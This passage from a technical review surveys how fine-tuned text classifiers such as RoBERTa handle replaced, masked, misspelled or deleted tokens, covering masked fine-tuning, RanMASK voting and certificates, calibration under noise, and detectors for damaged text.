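| | STENCIL | 83.5% | 89.3% | 5.8 |
| | Punctuated STENCIL | 85.0% | 87.0% | 2.0 |
| IMDb, RoBERTa | Ordinary text | 95.0% | 95.0% | – |
| | Noise, *η* = 100 | 89.0% | 92.6% | 3.6 |
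| | Noise, *η* = 150 | 90.0% | 93.5% | 3.5 |
| | STENCIL | 90.2% | 93.1% | 2.9 |
| | Punctuated STENCIL | 89.7% | 92.4% | 2.7 |
| QNLI, T5-small | Ordinary text | 88.1% | 88.1% | – |
| | Noise, *η* = 100 | 80.0% | 84.0% | 4.0 |
| | Noise, *η* = 150 | 81.1% | 84.4% | 3.3 |
| | STENCIL | 74.8% | 83.1% | 8.3 |
| | Punctuated STENCIL | 67.9% | 82.5% | 14.6 |

STENCIL alters every token, yet RoBERTa classified 83.5% of SST-2 texts and 90.2% of IMDb texts correctly when only the test texts were altered. When Harel and colleagues merged tokens into rare, unrelated representatives, which altered 93% or 94% of them, RoBERTa scored 60% on both datasets. The share of altered tokens therefore predicts the loss poorly unless the kind of replacement stays the same. A classifier fine-tuned on ordinary text can handle "joyful" in place of "joy" because it has already learned both words.

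Longer texts regain their advantage when tokens are replaced with similar ones. They had lost it when tokens were replaced using random pairs in the test texts only. RoBERTa did five to nine points better on IMDb than on SST-2, presumably because the replacements in a long review mostly convey the same sentiment as the original words.

On QNLI, STENCIL lowered test-only accuracy by 13 points and its punctuated variant lowered it by 20, compared with about five points each on IMDb. The losses were larger even though the texts are almost as long (62 tokens on average against 65). Harel and colleagues attribute this to altered text disrupting the logical connections that QNLI requires, but that doesn't explain why STENCIL did so much worse than noise. One possible reason is that STENCIL disrupts word matching, because it can turn the same word into two different tokens when its neighbours in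 the question and in the sentence differ. Moving a sentiment word by one place does little harm in a film review, but breaking a match could remove the model's main clue. Fine-tuning on altered text recovered most of the loss, so the altered text still contained the evidence in some form.

But T5-small is also a different kind of model from RoBERTa, and much smaller than RoBERTa's large version. Harel and colleagues didn't test RoBERTa on QNLI or T5-small on the film reviews, so the difference could come from the task, the model, or both.

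Narrower bell curves keep the replacement closer to the original token. With σ = 0.2, STENCIL in effect returns the nearest other token. At this setting, RoBERTa scored 87.0% on SST-2 under test-only replacement and 91.9% under train-and-test replacement. With σ = 1.0, it scored 83.2% and 86.4%, respectively.

The published results for window size are harder to understand. At σ = 0.2, an ordinary bell curve gives each adjacent token less than a hundred-thousandth of the weight, so window size shouldn't matter. It hardly affected standard STENCIL. But when the window grew from five tokens to nine, the punctuated variant's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 79% to 65%, even though the two adjacent tokens should have had nearly all the weight at both sizes. The program may compute the weights differently from the formula.

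The test-only SST-2 scores in the table above (83.0%, 83.5% and 85.0%) are too close to rank the three rules, because Harel and colleagues report scores for the same setting that differ by up to a percentage point.

### Synonyms, repetitions and typos

Tokens in real texts are rarely replaced through an embedding table. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) tested more everyday changes on RoBERTa-large and three other models, all fine-tuned on ordinary text. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on the Stanford sentiment data with at most one change per text.

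| Change | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | – |
| Repeating a word | 90.1% | 3.9 |
| Using a plural verb for a singular one, or the reverse | 88.7% | 5.3 |
| Changing the tense of a verb | 88.6% | 5.4 |
| Adding or removing a negation | 83.9% | 10.1 |
| Inserting a letter | 79.3% | 14.7 |
| Reordering neighbouring words | 77.5% | 16.5 |
| Hitting a neighbouring key | 75.1% | 18.9 |
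| Deleting a word | 74.5% | 19.5 |
| Replacing a word with a synonym | 74.2% | 19.8 |
| A common misspelling | 64.0% | 30.0 |

Replacing one word with a synonym probably does less damage than merging half the tokens into random pairs, even though the reported losses are similar. BERT lost only 3.5 points in Pham and colleagues' test when a single token was missing, and RoBERTa-base lost only about seven points on SST-2 when Talman and colleagues deleted all the nouns. Moradi and Samwald also found that further changes added little, with word-level changes causing an average loss of 11.5 points at one change per text and 14.8 at up to four.

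The scores for deletion, synonyms and negation each come from only 200 samples, which gives a standard error of about three points at 74% accuracy. Three annotators checked these samples and corrected the label where the meaning had changed. For synonyms, they checked 221 film-review samples to find 200 they could use. In a separate study, 20 participants judged only 39% of the samples with deletions, synonyms, negations or reordered words to be meaningful and consistent with the label, so the annotators may have been lenient. Moradi and Samwald describe the task as having five sentiment classes, but 94% would be implausibly high accuracy for five classes, so it is unclear what they measured.

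Two other studies found much smaller losses from changing words. *NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021) applied a large collection of text-changing programs to a random fifth of several validation sets. Programs that change words lowered RoBERTa-base's accuracy by an average of 5.8 points on SST-2 (30 programs) and 2.4 points on IMDb (25 programs). Two programs that change characters lowered it by an average of 16.5 points on SST-2 and 26 on IMDb. *SenTest* (Chavan, Patankar and colleagues, 2023) tested DistilRoBERTa, a compressed version of RoBERTa, after further training to produce sentence vectors. Replacing 20% of the words with synonyms lowered its accuracy on IMDb from 92.0% to 91.3%, and keyboard typos lowered it to 87.3%.

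Replacing words with synonyms can also lower accuracy. Chavan and colleagues found that it cut DistilRoBERTa's accuracy from 92.7% to 76.7% on short tweets labelled by emotion, and they couldn't explain the drop. A tweet has fewer words than a review to make up for a bad synonym, and automatically chosen synonyms can be very bad. For example, Moradi and Samwald's program changed the "diameter" of a golf ball to its "diam".

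Typos reduced accuracy considerably in all three studies. RoBERTa's tokenizer splits a misspelled word into smaller pieces, rather than turning it into an unknown token as Chavan and colleagues suggest. The vectors of those pieces may have little to do with the word, so to the classifier a typo can resemble replacement by unrelated tokens. But Moradi and Samwald's participants found that 94% of the samples with typos, repeated words or wrong verb forms were understandable and kept their meaning, so missing information can explain little of the accuracy lost to typos.

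## Fine-tuning on altered text as a remedy

RoBERTa did better on merged tokens when Harel and colleagues had also fine-tuned it on merged text. Three groups have used the same idea in training methods for texts with missing words. Hase and colleagues developed counterfactual training, and Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, developed masked fine-tuning, both to check explanations of a classifier's decisions. The third method, RanMASK, defends against adversarial attacks. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, introduced it, and Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) published a longer version of the paper under the same title.

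| | Counterfactual training | Masked fine-tuning | RanMASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary texts in each training batch | half | half | none |
| Share of tokens hidden in the other texts | 50%, 80%, 90% or 95% | anything from 0 to 100% | one fixed rate |
| Prediction | one pass over the text | one pass over the text | vote over many masked copies |
| Change in performance on ordinary text | −0.7 points (average of six datasets) | no loss (16 datasets) | −1.5 points (SST-2, 30% masked) |

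### Counterfactual training

For every text in a fine-tuning batch, Hase and colleagues add a damaged copy with the same label. They randomly choose whether each copy keeps 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, and which ones it keeps.

Many of these copies no longer contain any evidence for their label. If "a dull film" shrinks to "a", the copy is still labeled negative, while other copies that shrink to "a" are labeled positive. The training error on such copies is lowest when the classifier gives each label a probability of about one half. So the classifier presumably learns from the damaged copies to use whatever evidence is left, and to give each label about equal probability when there is none.

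Counterfactual training raised accuracy by up to 22.9 points on test texts with words missing. Adding altered copies of the training texts doubles the size of each batch, but Hase and colleagues halved the number of passes over the data, from 20 to 10, so more training can't explain the gain. They measured it with BERT on SNLI, where the model compares two sentences. When Talman and colleagues ran deletion experiments, they recovered much more accuracy on two other sentence-pair tasks, QNLI and QQP, than on the sentiment task SST-2, so the gain for sentiment may be smaller.

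The method worked with mask tokens, deletion, blocked attention and zero vectors. The only remaining significant difference was 2.2 points between blocked attention and zero vectors, with 80% of the tokens removed.

### Masked fine-tuning

Madsen and colleagues leave half of the texts in each batch unchanged. For each of the others, they draw a masking rate between 0 and 100% and replace that share of the tokens, chosen at random, with mask tokens. They also keep an ordinary and a masked copy of the validation set, and select the version of the model that does best on both together.

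They tested this on 16 datasets with five training runs each, using both sizes of RoBERTa. Performance on ordinary text did not fall. The base size scored 94% accuracy on SST-2 and a macro-F1 of 95% on IMDb, about the same as Harel and colleagues' RoBERTa on ordinary text. Training took up to about twice as many passes over the data. For the large RoBERTa, it sometimes failed on two artificial question-answering datasets, in up to three of five runs. When they masked every training text instead of leaving some intact, performance on ordinary text fell and training often failed.

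The simplest check was to mask every token. This leaves only the length of the text, so a reasonable classifier should do at least as well as a baseline that always gives the most common label. RoBERTa did worse than this baseline after ordinary fine-tuning but matched it after masked fine-tuning. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, always giving the more common answer scores 62%, and always giving the other scores 38%. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't train a model to prefer the more common answer when every token is masked.

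This check is much less informative for sentiment, where the two labels are about equally common. A classifier that gives every masked text the same label has an accuracy of 49% or 51% on SST-2, depending on the label, and a macro-F1 of 33% on IMDb with either label.

RoBERTa handles masked text poorly after ordinary fine-tuning, even though it processed billions of mask tokens in pre-training. Madsen and colleagues suspect that it forgets the mask token during fine-tuning, when the token never appears. One of their side results supports this. They fine-tuned only on ordinary text but used masked validation texts to choose which version of the model to keep. This often worked too, so some versions saved during ordinary fine-tuning could evidently still handle masks.

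### A statistical test for unfamiliar input

Accuracy on masked text alone can't show whether the text is still unfamiliar to the model, because nobody knows how accurate a perfect classifier would be with, say, 60% of the tokens missing. Madsen and colleagues therefore also examined the model's internal vectors with MaSF, a test other researchers had developed for images. For each dimension of each layer's vectors, MaSF records the largest value anywhere in the text. It then calculates how unusual that value is compared with those from the validation texts, and combines the results from all the layers into one p-value. A p-value below 5% is evidence that the text is out-of-distribution.

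Researchers masked the words that various explanation methods had marked as most important, from 10% of the text up to 100%. After ordinary fine-tuning, an out-of-distribution test usually flagged the masked texts. After fine-tuning on randomly masked text, it almost never did, except on a few datasets when every token was masked. Training on random masks seems to prepare RoBERTa for masks in chosen positions as well.

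The result has three limitations. As Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, this kind of test can reject the hypothesis that a text is familiar to the model but can never confirm it. The validation texts used for comparison were masked at random rates, which made masked texts look more normal than they would have next to unmasked texts. The model can also mislabel a text that produces normal-looking vectors.

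### How accuracy falls as more tokens are masked

Madsen and colleagues plot performance against the share of tokens masked at random, without listing the values. But it is possible to work out the average from two numbers they do publish. One is the area between the curve for random masking and the curve for masking the most important words. The other is the same area as a percentage of *A*, the area between the random curve and the score with everything masked. For one explanation method on SST-2, these are 12.2 points and 40.4%, so

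*A* = 12.2 / 0.404 ≈ 30 points

Since accuracy is about 51% with everything masked, it averages about 81% over all masking rates from 0 to 100%. The other explanation methods give the same value of *A*, as expected.

| Dataset | Nothing masked | Everything masked | Average over all rates | Average share of the lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (accuracy) | 94 | 51 | 81 | 70% |
| IMDb (macro-F1) | 95 | 33 | 85 | 84% |
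| CoLA (correlation × 100) | 59 | 0 | 29 | 50% |

The last column shows how much of RoBERTa-base's lead over the fully masked score remains on average. If performance fell in a straight line, this would be 50%, as it is on the grammar task CoLA, where almost any missing word can matter. On the sentiment datasets, most of the loss comes at high masking rates, and the model again keeps more of its lead on IMDb reviews than on SST-2 sentences. A larger model doesn't help much, as RoBERTa-large also averages 81% on SST-2.

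Masked fine-tuning needs only one model for a whole curve, whereas remove-and-retrain needs a new one for every share of tokens removed.

### RanMASK's vote

RanMASK masks the test texts as well, even when nothing is wrong with them. The idea is that an attacker's changes to a few words will be hidden in many of the masked copies. A program makes a large number of copies of the text, each with a different random selection of words masked, and the classifier labels every copy. The most common label wins:

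*g*(*x*) = argmax<sub>c</sub> *p*<sub>c</sub>(*x*)

where *p*<sub>c</sub>(*x*) is the probability that the classifier gives label *c* to a randomly masked copy of text *x*. Zeng and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "I truly like this movie", three labels and five copies, each with two words masked.

| Masked copy (… stands for a mask token) | Label |
|---|---|
| I … like … movie | positive |
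| I truly … this … | negative |
| … truly like … movie | positive |
| I … … this movie | neutral |
| … truly like this … | positive |

Positive wins with three of the five votes. In the main experiments, 1,000 copies voted on each text. The next table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on 1,000 unaltered test texts from each of two datasets. AG News contains short news items in four categories (world, sports, business and science).

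| Share of words masked | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92.4% | – |
| 30% | 92.4% | – |
| 40% | 91.2% | 96.2% |
| 50% | 89.3% | 95.7% |
| 60% | 84.3% | 95.7% |
| 70% | 83.3% | 94.5% |
| 80% | 81.4% | 92.0% |
| 90% | 49.6% | 91.1% |
| 95% | – | 85.8% |

RoBERTa without masking scored about 94% on both. Masking harms topic classification much less than sentiment classification, probably because most of the nouns in a sports report indicate that it is about sport, while a film review may contain only one or two words that express a judgement.

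These accuracies are not comparable with Harel and colleagues' results for merged tokens. When half the words are masked, each word is still visible in about 500 of the 1,000 copies, so the vote uses the entire text. RoBERTa's 85% with random pairs comes from a single pass over a text in which half the tokens never appear.

### When training fails

On SST-2, accuracy falls from 81.4% to 49.6% when the masking rate rises from 80% to 90%. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the sentiment of a text often depending on a single word such as "love", which is hidden in most copies once the rate exceeds 50%. This is also true at 60%, 70% and 80%, where accuracy was still above 81%, so it doesn't by itself explain the drop between 80% and 90%.

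A later study, *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024), makes a failed training run look more likely. It compared RanMASK with a similar method that deletes words instead of masking them, using RoBERTa-base and 1,000 copies per text for both.

| Share of words hidden | AG News, masked | AG News, deleted | IMDb, masked | IMDb, deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary RoBERTa) | 94.84% | 94.84% | 93.47% | 93.47% |
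| 80% | 93.91% | 93.33% | 90.23% | 89.60% |
| 90% | 92.43% | 91.72% | 86.87% | 88.26% |
| 95% | 88.86% | 87.75% | 50.00% | 85.58% |
| 99% | – | 25.05% | – | 68.02% |

IMDb's two labels are exactly balanced, so a score of 50.00% almost certainly means that the classifier gave every review the same label. It had enough evidence to do better, because at a rate of 95% each copy of an average review keeps about 12 words, and the classifier trained on text with words deleted reached 85.58% with the same number. The latter reached 68% even with about two words per copy.

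Huang and colleagues suggest that too many mask tokens may confuse the model. One possible reason is that attention averages over all positions in the text. With 95% of an IMDb review masked, about 220 positions hold the same token and only 12 hold words. Early in fine-tuning, the words may therefore barely affect the average, which leaves the model little to learn from. Deleting the words instead of masking them removes those 220 positions. AG News texts are much shorter, averaging 38 words, and the masked version trained normally at 95%.

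RanMASK also trains only on masked text, and Madsen and colleagues often saw training fail when they did this. Their method includes masking rates above 90% but leaves half of each batch unmasked, and they report no failures on SST-2 or IMDb. Keeping some unmasked text in every batch seems an easy precaution.

The AG News score at 99% deletion has a different cause. When each of 38 words has a 1% chance of being kept, about two thirds of the copies are empty. The empty copies all get the same label, and that label usually wins the vote. Because the four categories are equally common, this gives 25% accuracy.

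Lighter damage can even improve accuracy. On IMDb, Zeng and colleagues found that RanMASK with 30% of words masked was 1.5 points more accurate on unaltered reviews than ordinary RoBERTa, and Huang and colleagues' classifier gained 0.9 points with 50% deleted. Voting may account for part of these gains, since it averages out some of the classifier's errors.

### The certificate

The vote also allows a guarantee that no attack on a limited number of words can change the label. Suppose a text has *h* words, *k* of them stay visible in each copy, and an attacker changes *d* words. The proportion of copies in which at least one changed word is visible is

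Δ = 1 − C(*h* − *d*, *k*) / C(*h*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* words out of *n*. The other copies are identical before and after the attack. Let *p* be the share of votes for the correct label before the attack, and *β* the share among just those copies in which a word the attacker will change is visible. At worst, the attack turns all of these votes, so the correct label still wins if

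*p* − *β*Δ > 0.5

In practice, Zeng and colleagues estimate *p* cautiously from 5,000 copies and replace *β* with the overall share of correct votes.

Suppose a 20-word sentence has 80% of its words masked, leaving four visible in each copy, and 85% of the votes are correct. If the attacker changes two words, Δ = 1 − 3,060/4,845 = 0.37 and the left side is 0.85 − 0.85 × 0.37 = 0.54, so the sentence passes. If the attacker changes three words, Δ rises to 0.51 and the left side falls to 0.42, so there is no guarantee.

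Zeng and colleagues report that over half of the texts are safe against any change to two words on SST-2 and five on AG News. Both figures seem to be one too high. For a single changed word, the left side of the condition cannot exceed the masking rate, which is the share of copies in which that word is hidden. No text can pass at a rate of 50% or less, yet they report a median of one word at rates of 20% to 50%. The procedure they describe raises *d*, the number of changed words, until the condition fails and then returns that *d* instead of the previous value. When Huang and colleagues tested RanMASK on AG News, they got medians of two, four and four words at masking rates of 80%, 90% and 95%, compared with Zeng and colleagues' three, five and five.

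The substitute for *β* is a more serious problem. It is reasonable if the attacker picks words at random, but a real attacker would pick the most important ones. Suppose "love" is the only sentiment word in the 20-word review, and the classifier is always right when "love" is visible and right 60% of the time when it isn't. Then *p* = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. With *p* in place of *β*, the left side is 0.68 − 0.68 × 0.2 = 0.54, and the review gets a certificate. But the true *β* for "love" is 1, which gives 0.68 − 0.2 = 0.48, too low for a certificate. An attacker could reverse the label by changing that one word. Setting *β* to 1 for every text would make the guarantee sound, but fewer texts would get certificates.

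### Does training on one kind of damage help with another?

All three methods prepare a classifier for missing words. Real corruption also includes wrong and misspelled words, and whoever trains the classifier may not know which kind to expect.

Zeng and colleagues tested RoBERTa against several attacks, and their results give some evidence on whether fine-tuning on altered text helps. TextFooler and BERT-Attack replace words with similar ones, while DeepWordBug changes letters. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy under each attack after different kinds of training. RanMASK masked 90% of the words on AG News and 30% on SST-2.

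| Training and prediction | AG News: TextFooler | AG News: BERT-Attack | AG News: DeepWordBug | SST-2: TextFooler | SST-2: BERT-Attack | SST-2: DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.8% | 26.7% | 33.0% | 5.4% | 6.2% | 17.0% |
| Training texts with harmful synonyms added | 23.7% | 39.1% | 49.7% | 9.6% | 16.9% | 23.5% |
| RanMASK, average of the copies' scores | 42.7% | 30.0% | 45.4% | 8.9% | 9.5% | 21.1% |
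| RanMASK, majority vote | 55.1% | 41.1% | 57.5% | 12.9% | 11.4% | 27.5% |

The second row is the clearest case of transfer. The added training texts contained synonyms but no misspellings, yet accuracy under the misspelling attack rose by 17 points on AG News and 6.5 on SST-2. These gains are larger than those against TextFooler, which uses synonyms. The difference is probably due more to the attacks than to the training, since TextFooler can choose among up to 50 substitutes for a word and so has more chances to find one that works.

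Fine-tuning on masked text also raised accuracy under all three attacks, though none of the attacks uses masks. But RanMASK masks the test texts too, which hides some of the attacker's changes, so these results don't show how much of the gain comes from fine-tuning. On SST-2, the gain with averaged scores was only three to four points.

A majority vote can also make a classifier look harder to attack than it is. Attack programs make one small change at a time and keep those that lower the classifier's score for the correct label. If nearly all the copies agree, a small change doesn't move the vote, so the program gets no signal about which changes to keep. When Zeng and colleagues tested BERT on AG News with 5% of the words masked, accuracy under TextFooler was 13.2% with averaged scores and 68.6% with a majority vote, although the classifier was equally easy to mislead in both cases. They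 recommend averaged scores for testing defences. A vote would have no such advantage against random corruption.

### Missing words and wrong words

Training on masked text can teach a classifier to classify from fewer words, but it doesn't train the classifier to discount misleading words, such as those in "his buffers University". Mask training should therefore help compensate for the evidence that merging removes, but not for the false evidence that merging adds. None of these studies tested a mask-trained classifier on merged tokens.

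One remedy is to find suspicious words and mask them. A variant of RanMASK uses a BERT-based language model to estimate how probable each word is in its context, and masks improbable words more often. On SST-2, this raised majority-vote accuracy from 12.9% to 23.4% under TextFooler, from 11.4% to 22.8% under BERT-Attack and from 27.5% to 41.7% under DeepWordBug. Accuracy on unaltered text fell by about two points, perhaps because unusual words in a review often express an opinion.

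*MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) repairs the text instead of changing the classifier. It makes several copies of a text, masks 30% of the tokens in each, and uses a BERT model to fill the gaps with probable words. An ordinarily fine-tuned classifier then labels each repaired copy, and a vote among those labels decides the final one. The BERT model has to be fine-tuned on similar texts, but Gietz and Kalita point out that RanMASK needs a new classifier for each dataset and masking rate.

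MaskPure reports accuracy under attack up to 25% higher than earlier work, although its IMDb test used only 100 reviews, which leaves a standard error of up to five points. Hase and colleagues found that filling gaps with plausible words worked worst of five methods, but they removed up to 80% of the tokens. MaskPure keeps 70% in every copy, which gives the language model far more context. If every second token were wrong, as with random pairs, much of that context would be wrong too.

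## Confidence and explanations on altered text

A classifier that loses accuracy on damaged text does less harm if the problem can be detected from its output. The most obvious signal is confidence, the probability that the classifier assigns to the label it chooses. With two labels, confidence ranges from 50% to 100%. If confidence drops on damaged text, a program can pass the low-confidence cases to a person or ask for a cleaner copy.

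### Measuring calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence are right. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, point out that calibration is a property of groups of predictions and guarantees nothing about a single one. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A program sorts *n* predictions into bins by confidence and computes

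ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (*n*<sub>b</sub> / *n*) |*a*<sub>b</sub> − *c*<sub>b</sub>|

where *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of predictions in bin *b*, *a*<sub>b</sub> their accuracy and *c*<sub>b</sub> their average confidence. The result depends on the choice of bins, and it tends to be too high when bins contain few examples.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 reviews, and that replacing some of their tokens lowers its accuracy but leaves its confidence unchanged.

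| Bin | Reviews | Average confidence | Right on ordinary text | Right on altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 80 | 95% | 76 (95%) | 60 (75%) |
| Low confidence | 20 | 70% | 13 (65%) | 12 (60%) |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 on ordinary text and 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.18 on altered text.

If a program accepts every label in the high-confidence bin and sends the rest to a person, 5% of the accepted labels are wrong on ordinary text and 25% on altered text. The program still accepts 80 labels out of 100, so the extra errors don't show up in the acceptance rate. If the classifier were just as inaccurate on the altered reviews but less confident, a person would check more of its errors.

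### Accuracy falls faster than confidence

Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, fine-tuned three encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) and two generative models (GPT-2 and OPT) on unaltered text. They altered 5% to 95% of the words in the test texts in seven ways. They replaced words with a mask token, an "unknown" token or a synonym, made three kinds of single-letter typo, or rewrote words in "leetspeak", which turns "artful" into "@r7ful". The texts were film reviews from SST-2, tweets labelled by sentiment, and social media posts labelled for hate speech.

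Uncertainty was measured in two ways. The first is the entropy of the output probabilities, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. The second, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the classifier several times with randomly chosen internal values set to zero and computes the entropy from those runs.

Accuracy fell steeply as more words were altered. Uncertainty usually rose, but more slowly, and both measures of uncertainty behaved alike. The mismatch was clearest in RoBERTa, whose uncertainty rose only slightly on SST-2 although its accuracy dropped as much as the other models'. On SST-2, mask tokens, unknown tokens and leetspeak reduced accuracy the most, but the uncertainty of all five models failed to reflect this. On the hate speech posts, these three alterations made every model except GPT-2 less uncertain.

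The SST-2 results come from only 62 sentences, because Marjanović and colleagues needed texts in which people had marked the important words. At 75% accuracy, the standard error on 62 sentences is more than five percentage points. But on the 1,659 tweets, uncertainty also usually rose more slowly than accuracy fell, so the general pattern doesn't depend on the small SST-2 sample.

Gupta and colleagues measured RoBERTa's confidence on SST-2 sentences before and after shuffling their words, removing some of them or otherwise damaging the text. Its confidence averaged 99.75% on the original sentences and at least 98.39% under each of seven kinds of damage. The kind most similar to token merging replaced the less important half of a sentence's tokens with random ones. "Old-form moviemaking at its best" became "CBS scare 1966 moviem GS at; 200b; NZ add", and RoBERTa labelled both versions positive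 with 99.98% confidence.

RoBERTa's average confidence on this variant was 99.21%, and it kept its original prediction for 78.1% of the sentences. It had classified 94.04% of them correctly before they were altered, so its accuracy afterwards, measured against the gold labels of the original sentences, must be between 72% and 84%. ECE is at least the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so it was at least 15 points here.

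Harel and colleagues did not report confidence, so their results don't show whether RoBERTa was as overconfident when random pairs reduced its accuracy to 75%. It may have been less overconfident, since random pairs also replace the most important words.

One reason for the high confidence is the way softmax turns scores into probabilities. With two labels, confidence depends only on the gap *d* between their scores:

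confidence = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*d*</sup>)

In a two-class classifier, a gap of 6 between the logits gives a confidence of 99.75%, and a gap of 3 still gives 95%. Replacing tokens can therefore remove much of the evidence the classifier uses while leaving its confidence high.

It is less clear how unsure a classifier should be about such sentences. Gupta and colleagues tested people on damaged film reviews as well as on MNLI examples. An appendix reports that people correctly identified the sentiment of 49% of the damaged reviews, no better than guessing, and 83% of the intact ones. This suggests that readers cannot easily pick out the sentiment from the words that remain. RoBERTa did much better than guessing, so the damaged sentences contain some evidence of sentiment, but not enough to justify 99% confidence.

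### Training methods that improve calibration

*How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026) cites several earlier studies that found BERT-style classifiers poorly calibrated and often overconfident.

One remedy listed in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* is to add training texts with small edits that change the right answer. Adding them improved calibration in question answering.

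*From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models* (Jukić and Šnajder, 2025) presents JacHess, a method intended to make models less sensitive to their input. JacHess estimates how strongly each layer's vectors react to small changes in the token embeddings (the Jacobian) and how quickly that reaction changes (the Hessian), and trains the model to keep both small. The best version alternates ordinary fine-tuning with this smoothing step, which uses 1,000 unlabelled texts.

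The study tested BERT, its only encoder, by replacing tokens with the unknown token after fine-tuning. The table gives average scores on eight GLUE tasks.

| Tokens replaced | Ordinary fine-tuning | JacHess | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.2 | 78.3 | 3.1 |
| 5% | 73.6 | 75.9 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 72.1 | 75.1 | 3.0 |
| 15% | 70.3 | 74.2 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 67.1 | 72.9 | 5.8 |

More than half of JacHess's advantage at 20% was already present on ordinary text, so the gain in robustness alone is under three points. JacHess raised accuracy on ordinary SST-2 sentences from 89.4% to 90.6%. It also lowered average ECE across six two-label tasks from 0.042 to 0.035, but Jukić and Šnajder measured calibration only on ordinary text.

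In *ROAST*, Kim, Mao and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on SST-2 and averaged its ECE over ordinary sentences, sentiment data from other sources and adversarial examples.

| Fine-tuning method | Accuracy on adversarial examples | Average ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.3% | 7.1 |
| Dropping random words from the training texts | 69.5% | 7.3 |
| ROAST (noise in the token vectors, with updates only to the most relevant weights) | 72.6% | 5.5 |
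| Training the output layer first, then the whole model | 72.5% | 4.1 |

Dropping words made RoBERTa more accurate on adversarial examples but no better calibrated. Fine-tuning on altered text may therefore reduce errors without making the remaining ones easier to notice.

### Confidence thresholds on noisy text

Brom and Weigang tested what happens when software acts automatically on any decision above a confidence threshold. Such a threshold is meant to ensure a certain level of reliability, such as 95% accuracy among the decisions the software accepts. They studied models that read a text, a question and a list of options, and give each option a probability. One of these models, Laya, is built on the recent encoders ModernBERT and mmBERT.

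Confidence thresholds that met their target on clean text missed it on text with ordinary typing errors. A single typo could change a decision even when the classifier had given it a probability of 0.9999. In exploratory runs, training with noise raised accuracy on noisy text without lowering it on clean text.

Confidence still separated right from wrong answers, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.96. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A classifier can thus rank its answers well even when those above a fixed confidence threshold fall short of the target accuracy. Setting the threshold requires labelled examples with the same kind of noise as the real input, as well as a safety margin. Thresholds chosen only because they met the target on a sample missed it in 147 of 190 evaluations,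 even though the test data resembled the sample.

### Detecting damaged text

Low confidence is a poor test for damaged text. Gupta and colleagues chose a confidence threshold that lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on ordinary SST-2 sentences by a few points, yet only 36% of the damaged sentences fell below it. They had first applied temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a constant to make a classifier less overconfident. With two labels, this shrinks every gap *d* by the same factor, so it doesn't change which texts have the lowest confidence and can't help separate damaged texts from ordinary ones.

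They also concluded that better calibration doesn't improve a model's response to meaningless input, because better-calibrated models kept their original labels about as often as before. Temperature scaling could not have changed that result, since dividing all the scores by the same number never changes the label. A fairer test would have compared confidence on ordinary and damaged text.

Adding "invalid" as a third label worked much better. After training on damaged examples, RoBERTa recognised 96% of the damaged SST-2 sentences, while its accuracy on ordinary ones fell from 94.0% to 92.8%. But the training and test sentences had the same kinds of damage. In a separate experiment on sentence pairs, Gupta and colleagues trained on one kind and tested on the others.

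| Damage in training | Detects shuffling | Detects random replacement | Detects deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | 99.6% | 49.5% | 32.9% |
| Random replacement | 49.2% | 99.1% | 19.3% |
| Deletion | 94.4% | 82.9% | 94.8% |

Training on deletions transferred best. A detector trained on random replacements missed four out of five deletions, so a detector trained on one kind of corruption may offer little protection against another.

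A separate detector can also find damage without any change to the classifier. *Energy-Based Constraint Networks* (2026) trained one on the output of a frozen BERT, using 50,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and six kinds of corruption. Its overall accuracy was 79%, and it also recognised some kinds of corruption not in its training data, including 96% of paragraphs with confused demonstratives (words such as "this" and "those"). However, the test paired each corrupted paragraph with its original, which someone who receives a damaged review doesn't have.

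A detector for damage also rejects many texts that the classifier would label correctly, including at least 72% of the SST-2 sentences with random replacements. Predicting the errors themselves would be more useful. Garg and Beck did this for generative models with a simple probe on the vectors in an early layer. Of the 10% of corrupted prompts that the probe rated riskiest, 58% to 77% led to wrong answers, but these made up only 16% to 33% of all failures.

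### Word-importance scores

Many explanations of a classifier's decision give each word an importance score. A common method removes a word and measures the change in the probability of the chosen label *y*:

importance of word *i* = *p*(*y* | *x*) − *p*(*y* | *x* without word *i*)

The change in a classifier's confidence when a word is replaced is supposed to measure the evidence that the word provided. But the confidence can also change because the altered text is unlike the training data, as with the deleted pixels that Hooker and colleagues studied.

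In an SST-2 example from *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) replaced the words of a favourable phrase with the unknown token one at a time, starting with those that another explanation method had ranked most important.

| Word replaced (all earlier ones stay replaced) | Probability of "positive" | Change |
|---|---|---|
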